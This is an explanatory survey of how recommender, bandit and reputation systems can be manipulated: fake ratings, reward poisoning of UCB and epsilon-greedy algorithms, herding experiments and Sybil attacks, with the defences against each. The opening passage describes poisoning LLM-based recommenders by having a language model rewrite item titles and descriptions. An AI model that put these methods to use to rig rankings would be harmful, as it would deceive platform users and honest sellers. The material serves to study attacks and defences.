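*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) tests this on recommenders built on language models, which read item titles as well as users' histories. Rewriting an item's title changed its ranking only occasionally, and adding fake interactions made most of the attacks stronger. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a subtler method, which a seller could easily use on their own listing. A language model rewrites up to 10 percent of the item's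 description with words such as "exhilarating" while keeping the meaning close to the original.

Relying on covers and titles may not improve recommendations. On Wang and colleagues' main dataset, a model that saw only video frames, with any text masked out, placed 17 percent of the relevant new videos in users' top 100, compared with 11 percent for a model that also read covers and titles. The frames-only model had no such advantage on a second dataset. A creator can still manipulate the frames-only model by changing the video, though this takes more work. Replacing 5 percent of a video with footage from a popular one gained 3.4 points, and replacing half of it gained about 24 points.

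These experiments edited only new videos, so they don't show how much less an established video would gain. The title and cover should matter less over time on a platform that gives more weight to viewing data as it accumulates, but if their weight stays the same, old videos would remain open to the same edits.

### Extra exposure for newcomers

Operators also give new items some extra exposure, because an item that nobody sees will never collect ratings. A common family of rules for this, known as upper confidence bound or UCB, ranks each item by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

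$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward from showing item $i$ (such as the share of viewers who clicked), $n_i$ is the number of times the system has shown it, and $t$ is the total number of displays. After 10,000 displays, an item shown 1,000 times gets a bonus of about 0.14, and an item shown ten times gets 1.36. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the newer item ranks above the older one even if nobody has clicked on it.

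The bonus shrinks as the system learns about the item, but a seller can get it back by listing the same product under another name, because each copy starts with a count of zero. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) showed in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* that a standard algorithm fails to prevent this. The system's lost reward, compared with always showing the best item, then grows in proportion to time, so more experience does not solve the problem. They designed a hierarchical version of the rule that removes the incentive to add copies and keeps the loss growing only with the logarithm of time.

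The evidence is mathematical and checked with simulations, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how many sellers act on it. The attack needs no fake ratings, and it works as well on a ten-year-old marketplace as on a new one if the older one still favours new listings.

### New users

An attacker usually wants to sell a particular item and doesn't care which users see it, so new users matter mainly if they are easier to fool than others. They might be, because the system has only a few of their ratings to compare and may match them with the wrong people. A fake profile with every rating close to the item's average will look at least roughly similar to almost anyone's.

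Whether new users are easier to manipulate depends on how the system treats people with few ratings. Lam and Riedl's user-to-user system scaled down the similarity between two people who had rated fewer than 50 films in common, and ignored anyone whose similarity was below 0.1. Someone who has rated four films can share at most four with anybody, which caps the scaled similarity at 4/50, or 0.08. If the system applies the cut-off after the scaling, such a user has no neighbours, real or fake. The system must then recommend films another way, perhaps from a list of popular films, and the newcomer's risk depends on how easily that list can be manipulated.

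The shilling experiments described here reveal little about whether new users are easier to manipulate, partly because their datasets leave out the newest users. Mobasher and colleagues used a dataset in which every user had rated at least 20 films, and Mao and colleagues removed users with fewer than five interactions. These cutoffs are sensible for measuring how well a recommender works, but they mean that the evidence about new users is much thinner than the evidence about new items, and rests mostly on reasoning about the algorithms.

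### Fake reviews on real sites

Researchers simulated nearly all of these attacks on old data. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, instead studied suspected spam from real users of Yelp and Amazon. They trained five recommenders with and without the spammers. Predicted ratings for the affected items differed by only 0.09 to 0.16 stars on average, compared with shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 in earlier simulations. Shrestha and colleagues doubt that such small shifts are enough to promote or demote a product.

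Real spammers may be less coordinated than simulated ones, who all push the same few items with carefully built profiles. The spam labels are also rough. For Yelp, Shrestha and colleagues relied on the site's own filter, so any spam it missed counted as honest. For Amazon, they counted a review as spam if it gave 4 or 5 stars and at most 40 percent of readers' votes called it helpful, a rule that must catch some sincere but unhelpful reviews.

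The experiments did not separate new products from old ones or new users from established ones, and comparing their datasets gives only an unclear hint. The Amazon beauty products had about 9 ratings each and the Yelp restaurants about 500, yet spam shifted both by similar amounts. If the same amount of spam moved products with few ratings further, the beauty products should have shifted more. But spammers made up less than 4 percent of users in the beauty data and about 20 percent in the restaurant data, so the two differences may have cancelled out.

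Sellers have a motive to target new products, and some have acted on it. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to inventing quotes from non-existent critics to promote newly released films. Lam and Riedl also investigated their own site, MovieLens, after a long-standing user became convinced that people were frequently shilling new films there. They looked hard for suspicious ratings and found no evidence of shilling.

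## Does early manipulation last?

Whether fake ratings still matter a year later depends largely on where the honest ratings come from. In a plain average, honest ratings dilute the fakes if honest buyers keep arriving and rate the product as they would have without the fakes. For example, five fake 5-star ratings followed by 995 honest 3-star ratings give an average of 3.01.

An adaptive system's current state often affects which inputs it receives next, so early manipulation can sustain itself. For example, fake ratings can put a book on a shop's front page, where real readers find it, and fake complaints can keep buyers away.

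### The Pólya urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of this second kind of system. An urn holds red and blue balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If red balls represent purchases of one product and blue balls represent purchases of its rival, each new customer copies a randomly chosen earlier one.

If $r$ of the $N$ balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

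$$\frac{r}{N}\cdot\frac{r+1}{N+1} + \left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)\frac{r}{N+1} = \frac{r}{N}$$

Suppose each ball drawn from an urn is returned with another of the same color. The expected share of red then stays at whatever it was just after an attacker adds balls. Adding 4 red balls to an urn with 1 red and 1 blue raises the expected long-run share of red from 50 percent to 83 percent (5/6). Adding the same 4 balls to an urn with 50 of each raises it to about 52 percent (54/104). If each new ball were instead equally likely to be red or blue regardless of what the urn held, the small urn's expected share of red would fall back to 50.2 percent after 1,000 draws.

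These are averages over many urns, and any single urn can settle away from the average. After the push, red ends up in the majority in about 97 percent of the small urns and 65 percent of the large ones. Early inputs therefore move the urn more, and their effect lasts.

Real customers don't copy each other this faithfully. Suppose a share $q$ of them would buy the red product if left alone, $s$ is its current share of purchases, and each customer buys it with probability

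$$(1-w)\,q + w\,s$$

where $w$ is the weight they give to popularity. The expected gap between $s$ and $q$ then shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-w)}$, where $n$ is the total number of purchases. With $w = 0$ this is ordinary dilution, and with $w = 1$ it is the urn. With $w = 0.5$, the number of purchases must grow a hundredfold to cut the gap to a tenth. With $w = 0.9$, the same growth removes only 37 percent of it. Anything short of full copying lets the push fade eventually, but the product may be off the market by then.

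*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives a more general condition: a worse option can stay on top only if people choose it at a rate at least equal to its share of past choices. In the urn model the two rates are exactly equal, so whether early manipulation lasts in practice depends on how strongly people follow the crowd.

### An artificial music market

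For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. They divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started from zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

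The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads in a single list. In both, seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict, and these effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

The worlds diverged because their visitors happened to make different choices, not because anyone was attacking this market. This suggests that a few deliberate early downloads could also have changed the outcome, but it doesn't show how long the change would have lasted.

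To test whether the worlds were correcting themselves, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with the quality ranking. In the random-order experiment, the average correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78. A sample of the same size from people who saw no counts had a correlation of 0.79, so the correction was nearly complete. With the sorted list, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for the comparison sample, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt describes the correction as nearly complete in both experiments, but the results support this better for the random order than for the sorted list, which is more like a real shop.

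The follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), added manipulation. Salganik and Watts recruited 12,207 participants. After the market had run for a while, they inverted the download counts in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the fewest downloads and the least popular at the top with the most. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

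The inversion swapped the download counts of 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. Van de Rijt found that the worse song's lead shrank in all 20. The song ranked first before the inversion even overtook the one ranked last. Among the second half of later visitors, it had 75 downloads against 74 in one world and 99 against 58 in the other. The experiment ended while other songs were still recovering.

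This manipulation was far more extensive than adding a few fake downloads, because it replaced the download counts shown for the whole market. It also came after the songs had built up real download counts, so it is better evidence of how long false popularity lasts than of whether a launch is the best time to create it.

### When people can't see the alternative

Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment to see where the process would end. In it, 5,068 people made seven choices, each between two options, such as two pieces of modern art or two green ideas. Among participants who saw no information about popularity, 31 to 41 percent chose the less popular option, A. Other participants saw false starting counts that gave A about 93 percent of earlier choices. The first hundred chose A about half the time, the next hundred chose it a little less often, and the better-liked option eventually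 won a majority in all seven cases.

The result changed in another version, where popularity also controlled what people could see. Each participant saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, the system recorded A automatically. In this version, A kept its lead permanently in two of the seven cases.

The arithmetic shows why this version is so much harder to correct. Let $s$ be A's share of past choices and $c$ the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. The probability that the next recorded choice is A is

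$$s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,c$$

This exceeds $s$ whenever $c$ is more than one half. In the two cases that locked in, 54 and 55 percent of people chose A.

Even when most people prefer the alternative, A's lead disappears too slowly for any operator to wait. If $c$ stays at 40 percent, the formula implies that the number of recorded choices must grow about 400,000-fold before A's share falls from 93 to 50 percent. A recommender system that mainly shows people what others have chosen is closer to this version than to the one where everybody saw both options.

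### One false vote

The experiment closest to a real cold-start attack took place on a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied 101,281 comments, randomly starting some with a false up-vote and others with a false down-vote.

MIT News (2013) reported that when researchers gave a comment a false up-vote, the next person to see it was 32 percent more likely to vote it up than if the researchers had left it alone. These comments' final ratings averaged 25 percent higher. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

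On average, false down-votes did not have a lasting effect. Some readers added more down-votes, but others responded by voting the comment up. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the long-run ratings. Duncan Watts, who helped design the music market, told MIT News that the difference would be easier to explain if the site's users generally tended to vote positively. The difference may therefore not hold on sites where people are harsher.

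This is good evidence that one early input can have a lasting effect on real users. But news comments soon go out of date, so most may have stopped attracting readers before the effect could wear off. The researchers also didn't add false votes to comments that already had hundreds of real ones, so we can't compare the effect of an early vote with that of a late one.

In a 2014 field experiment, van de Rijt and colleagues gave zero, one or four donations to crowdfunding projects on Kickstarter that had not yet received any. Projects given four donations went on to collect 8.2 times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one, and the second difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain seems to have come from the first donation, but the projects the researchers donated to were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

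### Algorithms that choose what they learn about

In the experiments with people, visitors mostly decided what to try, but in many automated systems an algorithm decides. One kind, a bandit algorithm, repeatedly chooses among several options and learns the value of an option only by trying it. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, and researchers call each option an arm. Companies use these algorithms to choose which news articles and advertisements to show.

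The simplest kind of adaptive system tries its options for a while and then commits to one. Suppose a news site is choosing between two headlines. Headline A gets clicks from 10 percent of readers and headline B from 5 percent. The site shows each to 100 readers and then uses the winner permanently. If an attacker fakes clicks from six readers who ignored B, B wins by 11 to 10, and the site loses about 50,000 clicks over the next million readers.

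Testing each headline on 1,000 readers instead would raise the required number of false clicks to 51. It would also show the worse headline to 900 more readers, even if nobody attacked.

The site could instead keep updating its estimates and always show whichever headline looks better. This would undo the attack that promoted B, because B's recorded click rate would fall towards 5 percent as honest readers saw it, but it would not undo an attack that demoted A. If bots loaded headline A without clicking until its recorded rate fell to 4 percent, the site would switch to B and stop collecting data about A. On the news site with false votes, readers corrected the unfair down-votes because they could still see the comments. Here, honest readers would no longer see A, so they could not correct its recorded rate by clicking on it.

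### Attacks on bandits that keep exploring

Most bandit algorithms used in practice never completely stop exploring. The UCB rule adds a bonus to options with few trials, so it eventually returns to an option it has rarely tried. Another common rule, ε-greedy, usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often over time.

Continued exploration should let unaltered results correct an early mistake, but it does not stop an attacker who keeps altering results. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees each choice and its result, and can change the result before the algorithm receives it. This attacker can make UCB or ε-greedy choose a bad target option in almost all of $T$ rounds, with changes whose total size grows only as $\log T$. Running the attack for a million rounds instead of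 ten thousand raises the $\log T$ term by only half.

The attack needs so little manipulation because the attacker leaves the target's results alone and worsens only those of the other options. Once the algorithm favors the target, it tries the other options less and less often, so the attacker rarely has to act. If the attacker improved the target's results instead, it would have to alter them every time the algorithm chose the target, and the total manipulation would grow in proportion to $T$.

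Jun and colleagues don't show that early manipulation is enough, because their attacker can intervene throughout the run. It lowers a rival option's results whenever necessary, but only enough to keep that option's average below the target's. If the attacker stopped, a few unaltered results from a good rival could bring its average back above the target's.

An attacker who knows how long the algorithm will run can attack only at the start. UCB begins by trying each option once. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, points out that an attacker can make the first result of each of the target's rivals so bad that its exploration bonus won't get it chosen again before the run ends. The required manipulation grows only as $\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, though, the first result in Zuo's version of UCB must be at least 11 standard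 deviations below the target's average. This is impossible with clicks, because the number of clicks can't fall below zero.

An attacker can also use fake users. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) notes that fake users can submit feedback on any item, whatever the algorithm has just chosen, but each piece of feedback must stay within the normal scale. Suppose the algorithm uses the UCB rule with the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$ and the target succeeds half the time. If the attacker submits about 110 failures for a rival that nobody has tried, the rival's bonus stays below the target's success rate of one half until the algorithm has made nearly a million choices. Making that period ten times longer takes only about 18 more fake failures.

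The effect of an early attack lasts a very long time for the effort it takes, but it isn't permanent. A good rival recovers once the algorithm returns to it. If the rival really succeeds 60 percent of the time, each unmanipulated trial raises its average by more than it lowers its bonus, so the algorithm keeps choosing it.

Random exploration makes an algorithm harder to attack. Zuo proves that an attacker targeting ε-greedy must change rewards by a total of at least order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, because the algorithm keeps trying rival options at random however bad they look. Attacking UCB takes a total change of only order $\sqrt{\log T}$, even when the attacker doesn't know $T$ in advance, so Zuo suggests that this very popular algorithm may be the easiest to exploit.

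*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that an attacker can steer even algorithms that don't assume results follow a stable pattern, changing the rewards by an average amount per round that shrinks towards zero. The usual guarantee for these algorithms limits regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, but it does not cover fairness between equally good options. If two products get the same number of clicks, a seller can trick the system into always recommending one without causing any regret.

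### What continued exploration costs

Other researchers have designed bandit algorithms that limit the damage, mainly by continuing to test options that look bad and no longer relying on old results. The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) works in periods of increasing length. In each period it estimates the value of every option afresh and uses these estimates to decide how often to try each one in the next period. Options that look worse get fewer trials but still get some, at random moments. A hundred false results can ruin the estimates from a period of 500 trials but hardly matter in a later period of 50,000.

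If the attacker changes results by a total of $C$, the regret of this algorithm with $K$ options is at most on the order of

$$\frac{K\log^2 T}{\Delta} + KC$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next best. The attacker's contribution is proportional to what they spend and does not keep growing after they stop. Gupta and colleagues also note that no algorithm can avoid a loss on the order of $C$.

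The first term is the loss the operator accepts in exchange for this protection, and it applies even if nobody attacks. Without an attack, ordinary algorithms lose only on the order of $\log T$, because they give up on bad options sooner. *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption* (Li et al., 2019) extends the method to problems where options share features, so that trying one gives the algorithm information about others. The extended method keeps exploration separate from ordinary use, which multiplies the loss from corruption by a further factor of $1/\Delta$.

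These guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the false results before seeing which option the algorithm picks. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, show that this order makes a large difference. If the algorithm picks options at random, an attacker who acts first doesn't know which one it will try, so to keep the best option looking bad, they have to corrupt its result in every round, even when the algorithm doesn't try it. An attacker who acts second has to corrupt that result only when the algorithm tries the option.

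If the operator knows the attacker's budget $C$, the extra regret is on the order of $C$ when the attacker acts first and $KC$ when the attacker acts second. The algorithm that achieves $KC$ avoids ruling out an option too early by widening the usual margin of error. After $N$ trials of an option, it adds $C/N$, the most the attacker could have shifted that option's average. With a budget of 20, this adds 0.2 after 100 trials and 0.02 after 1,000.

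The difference is larger when the operator doesn't know the attacker's budget, $C$. Wang and colleagues offer several algorithms for use against an attacker who acts second, and the size of $C$ determines which one gives the best guarantee. One limits the loss to the order of $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$. Against that algorithm, a budget on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ is enough to cause a loss proportional to $T$. Ignoring constants, that budget is about a thousand units over a million rounds, while an attacker who acts first would need roughly a million.

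Wang and colleagues also adapt an earlier result, which shows that if an algorithm's regret without any attack is $R_T$, an attacker who acts second can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$ with a budget on the order of $R_T$. If the algorithm's normal regret is only $\log T$, the attacker therefore needs a budget of only about $\log T$ to take it over. To force attackers to use a larger budget, the algorithm has to perform worse in normal conditions. Theorists are still improving these bounds, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) extends the work to another family of bandit problems.

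An ordinary participant is weaker than the attacker in most of these proofs. Someone with a fake account sees what the site has chosen for that account before responding, but they can falsify only their own responses. If a site assigns its exploratory trials at random and an attacker controls 2 percent of the visitors, honest visitors will supply about 98 percent of the results for every option, including those the attacker wants to suppress.

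## Why are young networks easier to fill with fake identities?

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many false identities to gain influence meant for many people. Honest visitors can't outnumber an attacker who can pose as thousands of people.

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that a large network can practically never prevent fake identities without a central authority that vouches for its members.

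In his model, members know each other only through messages. The model favours the defenders because every message arrives and nobody can flood the network. A member who meets a new identity can test it directly or rely on other members who vouch for it.

In a direct test, two identities prove that they are separate by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as each solving a different computational puzzle within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can pass as 50 members. The tester also has to test all identities at once. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzles one after another for an unlimited number of identities.

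Vouching has similar problems. If members accept anyone whom $q$ accepted identities vouch for, attackers with $q$ identities inside can vouch for any number of others. And if honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of $q$ members. With $q = 10$ and 1,000 honest members, that gives the attacker 100 identities.

To limit fake identities, a network without a central authority needs members with nearly equal resources, tests that run across the whole network at once, and a rule that each newcomer have more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

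Nothing in the proof is specific to young networks. In the last example, the attacker ends up with about 9 percent of all identities whether the network has 1,000 honest members or 100. A small network may even be safer, because twenty founders can agree to run their tests at the same time, which a million strangers can't do. But Douceur warns that if members admit each other, an attack on the first round of identities undermines every later round, because the early fakes can vouch for the later ones.

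### What a fake identity costs

Young networks are easier to fill with fake identities mainly because they have fewer honest members, so an attacker needs fewer fakes to reach a given share, as with fake ratings. To make up one third of all identities, the attacker needs 10 fakes against 20 honest members and 10,000 against 20,000. If an identity costs 5 dollars, the first attack costs 50 dollars and the second 50,000. If identities are free and a script can register them, both attacks are cheap, and the network's age hardly matters.

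An attacker may need far fewer fake identities if most members are inactive. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, note that in realistic recommendation systems no more than about 1 percent of users vote on any one item. At that rate, 11 fakes could outvote the honest voters in a network of 1,000 people, while an attacker would need about 10,000 fakes in a network of a million.

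Some networks stay small on purpose. Anonymity services, for example, pass users' messages or payments through several independently run computers so that no single operator can trace them. In *Utilizing Public Blockchains for the Sybil-Resistant Bootstrapping of Distributed Anonymity Services*, Matzutt, Pennekamp and colleagues (2020) assume that fewer than 100 such computers may serve a much larger group of users. One adversary can then run enough computers to imitate the whole service.

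One proposed remedy is to make every operator solve a small puzzle at the start of each period to stay on the list. All operators must do this within the same limited time, which roughly meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests.

Renewal also stops an attacker from stockpiling identities. Suppose an attacker can solve 50 puzzles per period. If solving one puzzle gave a permanent identity, the attacker would have 2,000 identities after 40 periods. With renewal, the number stays at 50. Those 50 identities would make up half of a network with 50 honest operators but less than 5 percent of one with 1,000, so even this defence protects a young network less. An attacker with specialised hardware could also solve many more puzzles than an ordinary operator, so Matzutt and colleagues treat the design of the puzzle as crucial.

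### A reputation network on its first day

Many networks try to reduce the influence of fakes by giving more weight to members with good reputations. This can't work until members have earned different reputations.

In *Proof-of-Reputation*, Aluko and Kolonin (2021) propose such a system for a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Members rate each other after each interaction, and ratings from members with high reputations count for more. The members with the highest reputations, who together hold more than half of the network's total reputation, form a group that approves new entries. A decision needs more than two thirds of the group's voting weight.

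Everyone starts with the same reputation, which is 0.2 in Aluko and Kolonin's prototype. They call this the stage at which the system is most vulnerable, because nothing distinguishes honest members from malicious ones. They add that differences in reputation remain too small to be informative for the first few rounds.

On a network's first day, each fake identity has as much weight as an honest member. Suppose established members later rise to a weight of 0.6, while newcomers still start at 0.2. Each new fake then has a third of an established member's weight and is unlikely to enter the approving group.

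Smaller groups also tolerate fewer faulty members. Aluko and Kolonin's safety condition allows at most 4 in a group of 15 and would allow 49 in a group of 150.

This argument is based on the system's design. Aluko and Kolonin ran their prototype with up to 1,000 computers, but they measured how quickly it processed transactions and did not test attacks on it at different ages. The argument also depends on who joins first. If the first hundred members are colleagues who know each other, equal reputations do no harm until strangers join.

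### Members trusted in advance

A designer can avoid the equal start by choosing some members to trust before anyone has a record. The best-known example is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks troubled by fake files. It calculates everyone's trust by repeating the update

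$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

until the values stop changing. Here $t^{(k)}$ is the list of all members' trust values after $k$ repetitions, and these values add up to 1. The matrix $C$ holds members' opinions of each other. Its entry $c_{ij}$ is the share of member $i$'s positive opinion that goes to member $j$, based on how many more good downloads than bad ones $i$ has had from $j$. The symbol $\mathsf T$ means that rows and columns swap places, so that the multiplication adds up the opinions each member receives, weighted by the trust of whoever holds them. The list $p$ divides a fixed amount of trust among the pre-trusted members. If there are three, each gets one third and everyone else gets zero. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight $p$ receives.

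On the first day nobody has downloaded anything, so nobody has an opinion. EigenTrust treats a member without positive opinions as trusting the pre-trusted members, which makes every row of $C$ equal to $p$. The update then gives

$$t = (1-a)\,p + a\,p = p$$

The pre-trusted members hold all the trust at launch, and others gain some only when a trusted member has a good download from them.

This is a strong defence against fakes who praise only each other. Suppose nobody outside a ring of fakes has a positive opinion of anyone in it, and none of the fakes is pre-trusted. If the ring's total trust is $T$, the update requires $T = (1-a)T$, so $T$ must be zero however many fakes are in the ring.

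The defence fails if a pre-trusted member is malicious. Suppose one of three pre-trusted members gives good ratings only to its own fakes, which praise each other, while no honest member has rated anybody yet. The honest members' trust still follows $p$, so a third of it goes to the malicious member at every repetition. The total for this member and its fakes settles where

$$T = (1-a)\left(T + \frac{1-T}{3}\right) + \frac{a}{3}$$

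which gives $T = 1/(1+2a)$. With $a = 0.1$, the attacker holds 83 percent of all trust.

As honest members start to rate each other, their trust stops flowing to the attacker. Once they give all their good ratings to other honest members, the attacker's total falls to one third, and it won't fall further as the network ages. A bad choice of founder is therefore most harmful at launch, but some of the harm remains until someone changes $p$.

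Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted member should belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They expect the earliest members to be trustworthy because people have less reason to destroy a network they helped to build. This is plausible for a small research project, but much less so for a publicised launch where early members can make money.

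Simulations by Kamvar and colleagues show that the method works once a network has some history. When malicious members acted independently, fake files fell to around 10 percent of downloads, even if those members made up as much as 70 percent of the network. Many of the remaining fake files came from honest members' mistakes. But the reported results cover only the period after the network had settled, so they can't show how well pre-trusted members protect a network in its first days.

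### How much damage fakes do

*Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) measured the effect of a Sybil attack on a reputation system closely related to EigenTrust that also counts negative ratings. The simulated marketplace had 200 honest users and one attacker, who created fake identities to ruin another user's reputation. The fakes gave the target the worst rating and each other the best, and promoted users who disliked the target.

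When there were as many fakes as original users, the target kept about 40 percent of its reputation. Each of the first 120 or so fakes did more damage than each later one. If the damage depends on the share of fakes, the same attack on a marketplace with 20 users would take about 20 fakes, but Simone and colleagues did not vary the number of honest users in this experiment.

One test did vary the size of the network, while allowing all users to give themselves the top rating. Total reputation rose by about 20 percent in a network of 10 users and by about 1 percent in a network of 200, where each user's self-rating is one opinion among 200 instead of one among 10. This is clear evidence that single opinions matter more in small networks, but the test did not involve an attack. The networks also weren't new, because about 30 percent of the possible ratings already existed at the start.

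An operator can reduce the influence of fake identities by relying less on members' ratings and more on its own starting judgements (a larger $a$ in EigenTrust). Simone and colleagues found that this helped much more against Sybil attacks than increasing pre-trusted users from 10 to 100. But it also makes the operator's mistakes count for more and the system slower to recognise how users actually behave.

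They disagree with Kamvar and colleagues about how many members to trust in advance. In their simulations, a larger pre-trusted group reduced how much an attacker gained from self-promotion, provided the attacker was not in the group. The two recommendations address different dangers. A larger group dilutes the attacker's ratings, but each extra member is another chance to let the attacker in. Letting the attacker in seems the more serious danger at launch, when the operator knows few people well.

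Discounting old feedback can also make an established reputation system vulnerable in the way a young one is. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) simulated attacks on about three years of data from 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that its members run through a blockchain. From the twentieth week, the attacker added new fake identities every week. Discounting old feedback increased the attacker's gains, although Nasrulin and colleagues had expected it to reduce them because an attacker could no longer rely on an old reputation. The gains rose because the fakes always had fresh feedback, while much of the honest members' feedback was old and counted for less.

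The attacker in that study started as one of the ten most reputable members, so the result doesn't describe an attack by an outsider. Still, it agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which forgetting old data limits how much age protects a network.

Two rules limited the attacker. One made trust fade with each step away from a set of reputable members, and the other reduced the scores of members connected to the rest of the network through only one person. With both rules, adding more fakes soon stopped helping the attacker. The rules also lowered the scores of honest members on the edges of the network, where newcomers usually are.

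### Defences that use social links

It is much easier to create a thousand fake accounts than to persuade a thousand real people to vouch for them. Several defences rely on this difference. They map who trusts whom and assume that fake accounts can have any number of links to each other but only a few links, called attack edges, to honest members.

Mohaisen and Kim describe how SybilGuard, one of the first such defences, works. Each member sends a message from friend to friend along a random route. Everyone on the route records that member's cryptographic key and can later act as a witness. To check a newcomer, a member compares the newcomer's route with their own. If the two routes cross, and the witness at the crossing confirms the newcomer's key, the member accepts the newcomer. In a well-connected network, two long enough routes from honest members almost always cross. A route that starts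 among the fakes can reach the honest part of the network only through an attack edge, so having few attack edges limits how many fakes are accepted.

SybilLimit replaces the one long route with many short ones and compares only the last link of each. This lets it tolerate more attack edges. For a network of $n$ members, the tolerated number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n}\ \text{ for SybilGuard, and }\ \frac{n}{\log n}\ \text{ for SybilLimit}$$

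If a network grows from 1,000 members to a million, SybilGuard can tolerate about 16 times as many attack edges and SybilLimit 500 times as many. The number of fakes that SybilLimit accepts per attack edge only doubles, because it grows in proportion to $\log n$.

An attacker who can befriend a fixed number of honest people is more dangerous to a young network, because a smaller network can tolerate fewer attack edges (friendships between fake and honest accounts). But a larger network is no safer if one member in fifty accepts a stranger's request, because the number of attack edges then grows as fast as the membership, while the number the network can tolerate grows slightly more slowly.

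These guarantees also assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", which means that a short random route is about equally likely to end on any of its links. Designers have assumed that 10 to 15 steps are enough in a network of a million people, but Mohaisen and Kim report that many social networks have been measured to mix more slowly. They also describe work by Viswanath and colleagues showing that such defences essentially rank people by how well connected they are to a trusted member, and that tight communities distort this ranking.

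A young network could easily have too few links between its honest groups for the defence to tell them from fakes. Suppose a service opens with three groups of friends, from a university, a company and a sports club, and only one or two people belong to more than one group. Routes through the network from the university group rarely reach the club, so the defence may reject the club's honest members as fakes. A looser rule would admit them, but it would also admit a group of fakes with one or two links to the university, because the pattern of links alone can't distinguish the two groups.

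People on a new service may also accept link requests from strangers to have some connections, which would break the assumption that links represent trust. The service's age matters little to either effect if it imports its map of links from an older source, such as its users' phone contacts. Mohaisen and Kim's survey contains no test of these defences on the same network at different ages, so the argument that young networks break the assumptions is based on what such networks are likely to look like.

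### Members who can always start again

Even a ten-year-old network has new members, and some of them may be old members using new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to analyze the harm this causes.

In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. In every period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the members leave and the same number of new people join.

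If people can't change their names, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, and cooperation is nearly complete. But if people can change names freely, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Members could punish everyone after any cheating, but then one troublemaker, or one person pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole network.

The solution that survives is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them in return. This makes an established name worth keeping. In a large network where people make occasional mistakes, the average gain per member is then about

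$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If 2 percent of members are replaced each period, the network loses 1 percent of the possible gain. If 25 percent are replaced, it loses 14 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement can do significantly better, so some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable while names are free.

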